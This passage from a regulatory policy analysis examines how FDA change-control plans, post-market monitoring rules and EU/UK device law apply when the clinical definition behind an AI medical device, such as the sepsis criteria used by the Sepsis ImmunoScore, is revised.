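The FDA says that deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to put into interstate commerce. The agency can respond with a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer who thinks a deviation is too minor to matter should discuss it with the FDA's review staff.

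### The treatment of reference standards

In the December 2024 text, the FDA defines the reference standard as the "most suitable standard" for establishing each patient's true condition, and the manufacturer has to justify the standard it chooses. Appendix A lists questions a protocol might answer. If clinicians supply the diagnoses, how many clinicians are there, what are their qualifications, what information do they see, and how does the company settle disagreements? What happens when the standard gives an unclear result? Does the company use the same standard for training and testing?

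The FDA also asks whether the standard for the update differs from the one used for the original authorisation, so it accepts that the two may differ. A manufacturer can declare and explain the difference in its plan, and reviewers can then decide whether the evidence will still be comparable.

A manufacturer could also address a new definition in its answers to related questions. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will keep its data relevant as clinical practice and disease conditions change, and how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that performance reflects the current standard of care. But the FDA doesn't specifically mention revised diagnostic criteria in any of the questions, so a manufacturer could answer them all by describing only new scanners and an ageing population.

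The example most relevant to a change of standard, in Appendix B, is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer has a plan to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, because it had too little data on them when it built the device. In one scenario, it retrains the model, checks the recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events as the protocol requires, and releases the update at the relevant hospitals without needing a new application.

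In the other version, the manufacturer collected new data and retrained the model as planned, but "had to implement a reference standard that was different" from the protocol's. The FDA says the manufacturer must submit a new application. It doesn't say why the standard changed, or whether the new standard was better or the model improved, so the rule seems to apply even when the new standard is better. The FDA is also firmer here than in its general account of the decision path, where it says only that a departure from the protocol is "likely" to require a new application.

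The other examples show what the agency has in mind when it talks about planned changes.

| Hypothetical device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retrain to reduce false alarms | Claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Add phones and tablets with suitable cameras | Use a thermal camera, or offer the software to patients |
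| Ventilator software | Retrain for patients with a particular condition | Retrain for them using a different reference standard |
| Ultrasound assistant | Retrain to detect abnormalities more accurately | Claim better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Raise sensitivity and add X-ray machines | Detect collapsed lungs as well |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Find lesions faster | Include patients outside the intended population, or change the dose |

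No manufacturer in these examples plans to adopt a new reference standard, but the devices are hypothetical and the FDA says they do not represent any it has authorised. Most real devices have no plan approved in advance. For those that do, readers can check the public summary, which the FDA recommends should list the planned modifications, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of changes, without disclosing trade secrets. A summary can follow that advice without naming the reference standard for future updates.

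### A device built on Sepsis-3

The Sepsis ImmunoScore shows how these rules might apply to a real product. The FDA authorised it for the US company Prenosis in April 2024, through the De Novo route. It estimates whether an adult has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, and is intended for patients whose doctors suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The locked model takes up to 22 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests. It produces a score from 0 to 100 and places the patient in one of four risk categories.

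According to *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary from the consultancy Innolitics, the score indicates a patient's risk of meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria. The manufacturer trained the model on 2,366 patients from three hospital sites. The reference standard for who had sepsis came from software that applied a coded version of Sepsis-3 to the records and from a team of three physicians who reviewed the charts.

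The company then tested the model on 746 patients from three different sites. Three physicians read each chart without seeing the model's result. They decided whether the patient had an infection and failing organs, and whether the infection had caused the organ failure. Sepsis began when the patient's SOFA score, the measure of organ function in Sepsis-3, rose by at least two points because of the infection. If a physician could not tell, the company recorded the case as indeterminate but also asked the physician to decide anyway. Against a target of 0.75, the model's AUC was 0.81 when the majority opinion counted as the truth and 0.84 among patients on whom all three physicians agreed.

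| Risk category | Score | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–12.2 | 232 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 12.2–30.6 | 157 | 20 | 12.7% |
| High | 30.6–87.2 | 276 | 101 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 87.2–100 | 33 | 23 | 69.7% |

These figures use the majority opinion. If "high" and "very high" count as a positive result, the device flagged 124 of 151 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. The FDA was concerned about the seven patients in the low category, because a low score might delay treatment. The company therefore compared the missed patients with the whole sepsis group and found they had generally fared better. Their organs were also in better condition, with a median peak SOFA score of 3 in the low category and 2 in the medium category, against 4 for all patients with sepsis.

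Those low SOFA scores are reassuring about the harm from missed cases, but they also mean that a small revision to the scoring could noticeably change the sensitivity figure. A patient needs a rise of two points to count as having sepsis, so at least half of the missed patients in the medium category had only just qualified. A revision could remove such patients from the sepsis group or add similar ones. With the device's own scores unchanged, sensitivity would rise to 88% if ten of the missed patients no longer counted, or fall to 77% if ten more patients from the lower two categories were counted as having sepsis.

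SOFA-2 is a revision of this kind, although the experts responsible for Sepsis-3 have not rewritten the definition to use it. If they did, the standard behind the ImmunoScore's authorisation would be out of date, but the ImmunoScore's inputs and outputs would stay the same because it does not take the SOFA total as an input.

Prenosis does not seem to have had an approved plan for changing the definition. According to its December 2024 guidance, the FDA refers to an authorised plan by title and version in the letter of authorisation. The FDA's letter to Prenosis (FDA, 2024) contains no such reference. The company could not have named SOFA-2 in a plan anyway, because it applied in May 2023, more than two years before the new score came out.

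### Four responses to a new standard

Prenosis could leave the device unchanged. The FDA's rules on modifications apply when a manufacturer changes its device, and here only the definition of sepsis would have changed. The authorisation letter requires Prenosis to have a plan for checking how well the device performs in real use and for telling users the results, but it does not specify which definition of sepsis to check it against. If the company kept using the original SOFA score, it could report stable performance while doctors who had adopted SOFA-2 saw more wrong answers.

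Changing the printed labelling would at least tell doctors about the difference. The FDA already requires labelling for this type of device to describe the "ground truth", meaning the reference standard used in development and testing. Prenosis could state prominently that it tested the device with the original SOFA score and that results under SOFA-2 might differ. That clarification would probably not need a new application, but a claim that the device works equally well under the new criteria might, because it goes beyond the evidence the FDA reviewed. Similarly, the manufacturer in the patient monitor example needs an application to advertise an ability that its retrained model already has.

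To support such a claim, Prenosis would have to find out which of the 746 test patients met the new definition. Having three physicians reread every chart would take 2,238 reviews. The company has rechecked a smaller number of cases before, to address possible bias. The physicians in its main study worked at the hospitals that had treated the patients, which the FDA advises against because it could bias their judgement. Prenosis therefore had 70 of the cases judged again by two other methods, one using physicians from other sites. The three sets of answers agreed with one another in 96% to 99% of cases.

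That check was designed to pass if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for agreement was at least 80%. The same pass mark would be too lenient for a change of definition. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the two versions of SOFA agreed on almost 90% of the patients, yet thousands of patients changed status. New labelling would also leave the risk categories unchanged, so the screen could still read "sepsis unlikely" for a patient whom doctors now consider to have sepsis.

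A plan that covered the new standard would allow Prenosis to retrain the model and adjust the categories without another application. Now that SOFA-2 is public, a manufacturer could name it in a plan and explain how it will relabel its data. The FDA would find it much harder to authorise a promise to adopt whatever definition comes next, because it wants changes to be specific enough to verify and validate. For an unpublished definition, a manufacturer might at best commit to a method, such as having the same number of physicians reread the same test charts. The FDA has not said whether it would accept that.

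A pass mark set under the old definition may be unsuitable under the new one. In the invented example of a widened definition, a model had a sensitivity of 80% under the old criteria and 63% under the new ones. If retraining raised the second figure to 72%, the update would be better for patients as doctors now diagnose them, but a protocol that required at least the original 80% would block it. A narrower definition could let a model pass without any improvement. To avoid both problems, the protocol could require the company to test the old and new models on the same patients, using both sets of labels. Results on the old labels could be compared with the evidence the FDA first reviewed, and results on the new labels would show whether the update helps.

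Hospitals may also adopt a new definition at different times. A plan can allow local updates if it explains which local conditions justify them, so a manufacturer could in principle release the SOFA-2 version only to hospitals that have switched. The manufacturer would then have to maintain and monitor two versions, and make sure that doctors who work at more than one hospital know which version they are using.

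By law, a company that uses an existing device as its predicate may compare its own product only with the version authorised before any changes under a plan, according to FindLaw's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*. If Prenosis had used a plan to move the ImmunoScore to SOFA-2, a competitor with a SOFA-2 device would have to compare it with the version based on the original SOFA until the FDA cleared the updated ImmunoScore in a separate 510(k).

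Without a suitable plan, changing the model's reference standard requires a new application, which for this type of device is a 510(k). Prenosis could use its existing product as the predicate, submit test results under the new definition, and ask for a plan to cover later updates. The FDA says it would concentrate on the parts of the device that had changed most. The original De Novo review took nearly 11 months, from May 2023 to April 2024, but it was the first for this type of device, and a 510(k) might well be faster. Prenosis could keep selling the old version during the review.

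### When new criteria change the intended use

Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects them to stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for. It makes an exception for some changes to the indications, such as specifying use with an additional device, but considers most too hard to assess in advance.

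The ImmunoScore's indications refer to "sepsis" without naming Sepsis-3, so Prenosis would not have to change them if the definition changed. If they had referred to "patients meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria", the company would have had to change the indications as well as the model, and a plan would probably not have covered that. A manufacturer therefore has some reason to prefer general wording, but the same authorised sentence can then come to describe a different group of patients.

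Whether that amounts to a new intended use should depend on what doctors do with the result. The patients SOFA-2 added and those it removed had similar death rates, so after a switch to SOFA-2 it would be reasonable to say that the device still detects the same illness. The move from the 1991 criteria to Sepsis-3 is harder to judge because patients with an infection and two signs of inflammation but healthy organs no longer count as having sepsis. If a device once prompted doctors to treat such patients early and now leads them to wait for signs of organ damage, its medical purpose has arguably changed, even though its name and indications have not.

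The FDA's examples support this emphasis on use. The manufacturer of the feeding tube software trains a second function on the same images and achieves the same accuracy, but must submit a new application because the software now looks for a different condition. The manufacturer of the skin lesion software must submit one if patients, rather than doctors, will use it.

A new definition can also change the recorded time of onset. This matters for the ImmunoScore, which claims both to detect sepsis that is already present and to predict it up to 24 hours ahead. Prenosis tested these claims separately by dividing the patients with sepsis according to whether the score came before or after the onset the physicians had identified. Onset is earlier under SOFA-2 for some patients and later for others, so switching to it could turn some of the device's predictions into late detections and move other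 patients outside the 24-hour window. The manufacturer would have to support both claims again, even if the number of patients with sepsis hardly changed.

### Is the restriction justified?

The strictness of the ventilator example is easy to defend, because the FDA authorises a device based on its performance against a particular standard, and a manufacturer free to change that standard could choose an easier one. The AUC of Dutta and colleagues' unchanged sepsis model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, and a company could present such a difference as an improvement in its product. Fixing the standard in advance prevents this and lets reviewers question the choice before the company knows the results.

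When the reference standard becomes outdated, the restriction makes keeping the old definition easier for the company, even though doing so is worse for users. A company with a plan to retrain its model can keep using the old definition without ever filing another application, but it has to stop and apply if it switches to the definition that doctors now use. Keeping the old definition also conflicts with the FDA's own aims for data management, which include a reference standard that represents the best available way to determine the truth. After a revision, the manufacturer may be unable to meet that aim while following its protocol.

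Some delay is worth accepting if the new definition changes who receives treatment, because the FDA should see evidence about the added patients. The case for a full application is weaker when the change is small, the manufacturer has relabelled its original test data, and the model performs at least as well under both definitions. The guidance's ventilator example does not distinguish between these cases, and a manufacturer can have them treated differently only by writing the distinction into a plan beforehand.

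If the protocol is vague, the definition used to train the model could also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a protocol specifies Sepsis-3 with the original SOFA score, a switch to SOFA-2 clearly departs from it. But if it only requires three physicians to decide from the chart whether the patient had sepsis, those physicians may adopt new criteria as their own practice changes. The company could then follow its protocol and still train the model on a mixture of old and new labels. In Rahmani and colleagues' simulation, such a mixture made retrained models worse. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for the written diagnostic criteria and their version, as well as the number of physicians.

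A manufacturer does not have to obtain a plan, or to use one it has. In the webinar transcript, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), an agency official calls a plan a "fully optional mechanism". Under the December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer does not deviate from its plan by choosing not to make the changes in it. A company could therefore obtain permission to adopt SOFA-2 and never use it, and a hospital that had adopted the new score could not invoke the plan itself. The FDA can require notice when a device does not function as intended under its plan, but this would not obviously help the hospital, since a locked model that still applies the old definition is working as the manufacturer designed it.

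## What monitoring does the FDA expect once a device is in use?

Federal rules require a manufacturer to investigate complaints about its device and report serious harm, but in most cases they do not require it to keep measuring its model's accuracy. The FDA recommended this in draft guidance in January 2025 and has since asked the public twice for ideas on how to do it.

| What the manufacturer does | Legal status | When it applies |
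|---|---|---|
| Runs a quality system that covers complaints, faulty products and corrective action | Binding | Throughout the device's life |
| Reports deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Binding | After a malfunction, or harm the device may have contributed to |
| Reports corrections and removals | Binding | When it fixes or withdraws devices in use because of a health risk |
| Follows a monitoring plan | Binding for some devices | When the FDA has made the plan a condition for that device or type of device |
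| Follows a monitoring plan | Recommended in a draft | Other AI-enabled devices |
| Repeats benchmark tests and has clinicians review samples | Under discussion | Generative AI devices |

### The binding rules

The broadest duties come from the quality system rules in Part 820 of the federal regulations. A manufacturer must validate its design against users' needs and the intended use, and review design changes before making them. It must also control products that do not meet their specifications, and use complaints and other data to look for the causes of faults. Since 2 February 2026, most of the detail has come from ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA's draft guidance on the life cycle of these devices, describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar.

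These rules suit a fault in the device better than a change in medicine. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that design changes trigger verification after release, but performance can drift without a design change. If a hospital switches from the original SOFA score to SOFA-2, the design of its sepsis model stays the same, so the manufacturer has nothing new to verify. The problem is most likely to enter the quality system through a complaint. If a doctor writes that the alerts no longer match the hospital's diagnoses, the manufacturer has to deal with the complaint, but it may conclude that the device is working as designed.

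Injury reports are even less likely to reveal a changed definition. No model catches every case, so a case missed because of the new criteria looks like an ordinary error. Somebody would see the pattern only by comparing many outputs with diagnoses made under those criteria. The FDA expects users to have trouble noticing a change in performance when a process is highly automated, or when a model predicts something that a different professional later confirms. For example, an emergency doctor may see a low sepsis score, and a colleague in intensive care may diagnose sepsis the next day without knowing the score.

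The FDA can impose stricter duties on particular devices. When it authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it can make a monitoring plan a "special control", a requirement for every device of that type, including competitors' products. The Sepsis ImmunoScore's authorisation letter includes one. For a high-risk device, the agency can make a plan a condition of premarket approval. For a 510(k), the route most AI-enabled devices take, it generally does not require a plan unless a special control for that type of device already does.

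The FDA also generally does not assess compliance with the quality system rules in its 510(k) reviews. In some cases it may examine part of the quality system before authorisation to make sure that performance will hold up. Otherwise, a device can reach the market without a reviewer having checked how the manufacturer will detect a decline in the model's performance.

### The draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices

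In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA advises manufacturers in general to have a performance monitoring plan as part of their quality system. It recommends that a company relying on monitoring to control a risk include the plan in its marketing application. The guidance would not be binding even if finalized. The FDA recommends these plans because models depend heavily on their training data and the conditions of use change, so testing before release may not control every risk.

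A plan should explain how the company will collect and analyse data to detect a change in performance, and how it will judge the effect on safety. It should also describe how the company will deploy updates or other remedies in good time and tell users what it has found. Some remedies will not need a new application, and the FDA suggests using a PCCP, the pre-authorised plan for changes, to prepare for those that do.

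The manufacturer should also watch for possible causes of a decline. The FDA lists four examples. A change of definition is not one of them, though a new definition might show up indirectly under some of them.

| Cause in the FDA's list | Would a new definition show up? |
|---|---|
| Changes in patient demographics or disease prevalence | Sometimes, if the number of recorded diagnoses changes |
| Shifts in input data | Only if the new criteria lead doctors to order different tests or record different codes |
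| Corrupted input data, such as missing values or duplicate records | No |
| Changes in users' behaviour or demographics | Possibly, if doctors begin to override the model more often |

Prevalence is the most promising of these, but it can understate the change, as it did when Zhu and colleagues replaced SOFA with SOFA-2.

The draft discusses reference standards in its advice on data for the marketing application, not in its advice on monitoring. For the application, the FDA asks for much the same details as in its guidance on PCCPs, and says that evidence from current medical and regulatory practice validates the standard.

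A company that applied in 2024 with Sepsis-3 and the original SOFA score was using current practice. If a committee later adopts SOFA-2 for diagnosis, the same standard may no longer be "current" and so may no longer fit the FDA's description, but the monitoring advice doesn't include a step for the company to check this. Adding revised diagnostic criteria to the list of causes would close much of this gap.

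Two of the FDA's recommendations on printed labelling could help a hospital do its own checks. The FDA wants the labelling to describe the criteria and expertise behind the reference standard, which the hospital could compare with the definition its own doctors use. When safe use depends on monitoring by the user, the labelling should also give instructions for monitoring and describe any tools for it. The agency recognises that the same word can mean different things at different sites. For example, a manufacturer may use "sex" to mean sex at birth, while a hospital uses it to mean the sex patients report. That example concerns an input at installation, but the meaning of "sepsis" can also differ between a manufacturer and a hospital, and the difference can arise years after installation.

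When it published the draft, the FDA asked specifically for views on using a monitoring plan to reduce risk (Cardiac Interventions Today, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The comment period ran until April 2025. A year later Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told a conference that staff were working through the comments and planned to issue a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). The final guidance is on the B-list of the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which means the centre intends to publish it if resources allow. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. In July, the FDA's website still marked the document as a draft and "not for implementation".

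The device centre has had fewer people for this work. MedTech Dive reports that staff cuts in 2025 affected its experts in AI and digital health, though the agency reinstated some employees. It also reports that the only final AI guidance the centre issued after that year's change of administration was the one on PCCPs.

### The 2025 questions about real-world performance

In September 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), proposes no policy. The agency was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinical care. It said that developers evaluate many devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions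 change. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

In the background section, the FDA lists changes to clinical guidelines among the factors that may affect a system in practice. This is closer to a definition shift than any cause listed in the draft guidance. But the FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, whereas the draft guidance uses "data drift" for differences in input data. A respondent could describe a thorough system for monitoring inputs and reasonably believe it had answered the question.

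The questions fall into six groups: metrics, methods, data sources, triggers for action, user behaviour, and other lessons. On data sources, the FDA asks whether organisations use health records, device logs or reports from patients, how they deal with poor data quality, and how they feed clinical outcomes into model updates. It does not ask who decides the correct answer for each patient, which criteria that person applies, or what happens to earlier results when the criteria change, so an organisation could answer the data questions in full without mentioning its reference standard.

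The FDA raises thresholds in its questions about triggers, where it asks what prompts a closer evaluation and how respondents define and respond to "performance degradation". Whether performance has degraded depends on the metric, and the agency also asks how respondents define and weight their metrics. In the earlier example of a widened definition, PPV rose while sensitivity fell, so a hospital would start an investigation if its alarm was set on sensitivity but record an improvement if it was set on PPV.

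The FDA asks less about cost. It asks about barriers to monitoring and the incentives that helped, but not directly about who pays. Its question about how organisations balance review by human experts against automated checks also bears on cost. Software can cheaply compare this month's inputs with last month's, but somebody has to apply any new criteria to find out whether the outputs are right under them. Where those criteria depend on clinical judgement, this takes clinicians' time.

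### Proposals for generative AI devices

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. Generative AI produces open-ended output such as text or images, whereas most authorised models produce a fixed kind of score or flag. The FDA stresses on the paper's web page that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks the ideas for oversight after release might need them.

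The FDA is considering three forms of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer could periodically repeat its pre-release benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of outputs from time to time, or monitor the device for drift and declining performance.

Only some of this monitoring would reveal a change of clinical definition. A benchmark is a reusable set of test cases with agreed answers. Until the manufacturer revises those answers to match the new definition, a device that still applies the old criteria will keep its high score, and one that has moved to the new criteria will appear to have become worse. Clinicians who review recent outputs are more likely to notice the change, because they probably apply the criteria they use in daily work, though they may not all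 adopt new criteria at once.

The paper models its testing on medical careers, in which doctors train, obtain a licence, work under supervision and are periodically re-evaluated. Examiners would not use a 2015 answer key to re-examine a doctor in 2026, and repeated benchmarking would be much more useful if its answer key were also kept up to date.

Unlike locked classifiers, many generative devices rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update. The FDA asks how device manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates, and the law firm Katten (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A foundation model's training text may well describe several versions of the sepsis criteria. An update could therefore change which definition the device applies, even if no committee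 has revised the definition and the manufacturer has changed nothing.

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. There is a case for this, because open-ended systems are hard to test fully in advance. Lenz notes that the FDA has endorsed this kind of trade-off in guidance on weighing benefits and risks but has been reluctant to apply it. That reluctance seems sensible as long as checking inputs alone can count as monitoring. If the FDA is to rely on evidence gathered after release, that evidence has to include the correct answers for current patients.

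The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave widely varying advice (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *GenAI*). They came from patients, care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The FDA asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others should share the work of monitoring, and there is disagreement over who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing care providers want the companies that make generative devices to be responsible for safety and performance, because they see those companies as best equipped to evaluate the devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put more weight on the risks of poor regulation. Its *Chamber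 Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating risk by how independently a device operates and the consequences of an error, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It also calls for rules that are workable for the hospitals that use the devices.

The providers' argument is strong when a fault lies in the model, because the manufacturer knows the model best and is usually the only one able to change it. The argument is weaker when a clinical definition changes, because the hospital knows which criteria its doctors have adopted and holds the records needed to relabel patients. A manufacturer with sole responsibility for monitoring would still depend on the hospital for data. It might work for the hospital to report the change of criteria and supply a sample of cases, and for the manufacturer to test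 the model on them and pay for the work.

### Decision support outside the device rules

The Chamber also asked the FDA not to apply the framework to software that the law does not count as a device. Much of this software is decision support. To be exempt, a decision support tool must, among other statutory conditions, be for health professionals rather than patients, let them review the basis for each recommendation, and not analyse medical images.

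The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency considers, among other things, whether the software supports a professional's judgement rather than replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can check the basis for a recommendation. MedTech Dive reported that the revision removed some more types of decision support from device regulation.

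A model that reads chest X-rays is still a device, but a score that estimates readmission risk from age, laboratory results and past diagnoses may not be one if a doctor can see how each item contributed. An opaque neural network with the same purpose is less likely to qualify for the exemption. In the 2025 draft, the FDA accepts that users may not fully understand the basis of such a network's recommendations, even with complete information about its inputs and weights.

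The boundary may also be hard to maintain for software that converses with its user. Arnold & Porter cite the discussion paper's example of a tool that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues.

When a risk score falls outside the device rules, they don't require its supplier to run a quality system, report injuries or seek permission for changes. This makes a change of clinical definition easier to handle, because a hospital that controls its own score can retrain it as soon as it has new labels, while the manufacturer of an authorised device may need a new application. But the device rules also don't require anyone to check whether the exempt score needs retraining. If a hospital uses both authorised and exempt tools and leaves monitoring to the manufacturers, the exempt ones may go unmonitored.

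A doctor's ability to review a recommendation is a limited safeguard against changes in clinical definition. Suppose a sepsis score rises because a patient's creatinine is high. The doctor can see that input and agree that it matters, but still not know whether the developers labelled their training patients by the 1991 criteria or by Sepsis-3. The doctor would need that information to judge whether the score matches the current definition of sepsis.

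### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the think tank American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

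The proposal is attractive for handling changes of definition, because a centre that builds its own model has the training records, knows which criteria its doctors use, and can relabel and retrain without waiting for a supplier. Rules written for commercial manufacturers could slow such a centre down when its model needs updating.

One objection is that the same institution would build the model, use it and decide whether it still works. Relabelling can be expensive, and a centre short of staff might put it off. Congress could require an outside check after any major revision of diagnostic criteria, or require centres to publish the definition each model uses. It would also have to decide what happens when a model is used outside the centre that built it. A smaller hospital that adopts the model may have neither the original training records nor a team to retrain it, and would then depend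 on the centre much as other hospitals depend on a manufacturer.

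## What do European, British and international regulators expect?

In the EU and Great Britain, every manufacturer of a medical device must collect and assess data on it throughout its life. The US requires a monitoring plan only for some devices. Neither the EU nor Britain has a binding rule requiring manufacturers to check whether the clinical definition a model is based on has changed. EU law comes fairly close, because manufacturers have to judge their devices by the current state of medicine.

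### Surveillance under EU device law

The main EU law on medical devices is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Article 83 requires a manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system in proportion to the device's risk, and to "actively and systematically" gather data on the device's quality, performance and safety. The manufacturer must use this data to update the clinical evaluation, the assessment of benefits and risks, and the instructions for use, and to decide whether the device needs correcting.

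Annex III requires the surveillance plan to cover sources including complaints, incident reports, specialist literature, registers and public information about similar devices. A committee's paper on new diagnostic criteria is specialist literature, so a manufacturer that follows its plan should come across it. The plan must also contain indicators and threshold values that the manufacturer chooses for reassessing benefits and risks.

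Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices also write periodic safety update reports, at least every year for the two highest risk classes (IIb and III) and at least every two years for class IIa. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A sepsis model would therefore probably need a report every year. Each report is a good time to check whether doctors still define sepsis as the manufacturer did, although the MDR does not specifically require this.

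The manufacturer must also report a statistically significant rise in the number or severity of less serious incidents. A new definition could cause such a rise if doctors reported patients who met the new criteria but whom the model had missed. But doctors may not recognise the pattern, as with injury reports in the US.

### Approval of changes in the EU

If a committee redefines sepsis and the manufacturer retrains its model on new labels, the retrained model may well need a notified body's approval, but if the manufacturer leaves the model alone, there is no device change to approve. Under Annex IX of the MDR, manufacturers of the highest-risk devices need the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. For most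 class IIa and IIb devices, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers, but the MDR does not define "substantial".

The MDR has no equivalent of the American PCCP. Notified bodies say they may still accept some changes in devices that retrain themselves, but only within the scope of the original validation. Replacing the original SOFA score with SOFA-2 as the reference standard would fall outside that scope, because tests against the original score do not cover SOFA-2.

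In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would add PCCPs. These would let a manufacturer agree planned changes with its notified body in advance and then make them without a separate approval for each. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can become law. For changes of definition, a European plan would probably have the same limits as an American one.

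### Is a superseded reference standard still "state of the art"?

Annex XIV of the MDR requires manufacturers to specify in their clinical evaluation plans how they will judge the balance of benefit and risk, "based on the state of the art in medicine". Article 61 requires them to update the evaluation throughout the device's life, using surveillance data. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, defines the state of the art as what professionals currently and generally accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced option.

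Together, these provisions should eventually rule out a clinical evaluation that relies only on a superseded reference standard. Once doctors generally diagnose sepsis by new criteria, a sensitivity figure based on the old ones no longer shows how many patients with sepsis the device misses. The MDR does not state this explicitly, and a manufacturer could argue that "the state of the art" means only the other tests and treatments available to doctors. That reading is hard to defend for a diagnostic device, because comparing its accuracy with another test's requires a reference standard for both.

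It is harder to say when a new standard becomes the state of the art, because general acceptance takes longer than publication. The task force behind the 2024 criteria told clinicians to stop using SIRS to diagnose sepsis in children. A manufacturer that still evaluated a paediatric model only against SIRS would struggle to defend this at its next update. The experts responsible for Sepsis-3 have not yet adopted SOFA-2, so a manufacturer could reasonably keep the original SOFA score as its main standard for now and report results under SOFA-2 as well.

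Even when the standard has clearly changed, the manufacturer must re-evaluate the device but may not have to retrain the model. In Rahmani and colleagues' simulations, frozen models ranked patients almost equally well whether they had learned the 1991 criteria or Sepsis-3. A manufacturer with a similar result might show that its old model still does more good than harm under the new definition, and warn doctors about the patients the model tends to miss. If the result were worse, the manufacturer might have to correct the device, restrict its use or withdraw it. Notified bodies, which audit manufacturers at least once a year, could make this duty more effective by asking which version of the diagnostic criteria the latest clinical evaluation used.

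### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. AI medical devices are likely to count as high-risk because they already need a conformity assessment under device law, as Rotalinti and colleagues explain. They give August 2027 as the end of the Act's phase-in, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those for emergency patient triage.

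Under Article 72, the provider (for a device, normally the manufacturer) will have to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must use these data, which may come from hospitals, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data governance and human oversight. A device manufacturer can build this monitoring into the surveillance system it already runs under the MDR. Under Article 26, hospitals must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider.

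The Act deals with labels more directly than the MDR does. Article 10 requires a provider to have suitable practices for annotating and labelling data, and for stating its assumptions about what the data measure. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must describe labelling procedures where relevant. An inspector could use these records to discover that a model was trained on sepsis labels based on the 1991 criteria. But the Act does not specify what a provider should do when its assumptions go out of date, and a provider could argue that it complied by documenting them correctly at the time.

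Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment. Most authorised models are locked, so this exemption does not apply to them, but the Act's general definition of "substantial modification" also covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. A planned retraining on SOFA-2 labels would therefore probably need no new assessment under the Act, even for a locked model. The manufacturer would still need any approval that the MDR requires, so the benefit is small unless the MDR gains its own PCCP.

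The transition rules give manufacturers a reason to leave old models unchanged. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A manufacturer that retrained its model on a new sepsis definition in 2029 could therefore bring it under the Act for the first time, while a competitor's model that kept the old definition would stay outside it.

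Articles 72 and 43(4) in their current form might never apply to medical devices. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also move devices to a part of the Act's product list where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

### British surveillance rules

Great Britain's current surveillance rules, which amend the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, took effect on 16 June 2025 and resemble the EU's. Each manufacturer must have a surveillance plan, look for trends in incidents, and report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days. The rules do not specifically mention changes in diagnostic criteria.

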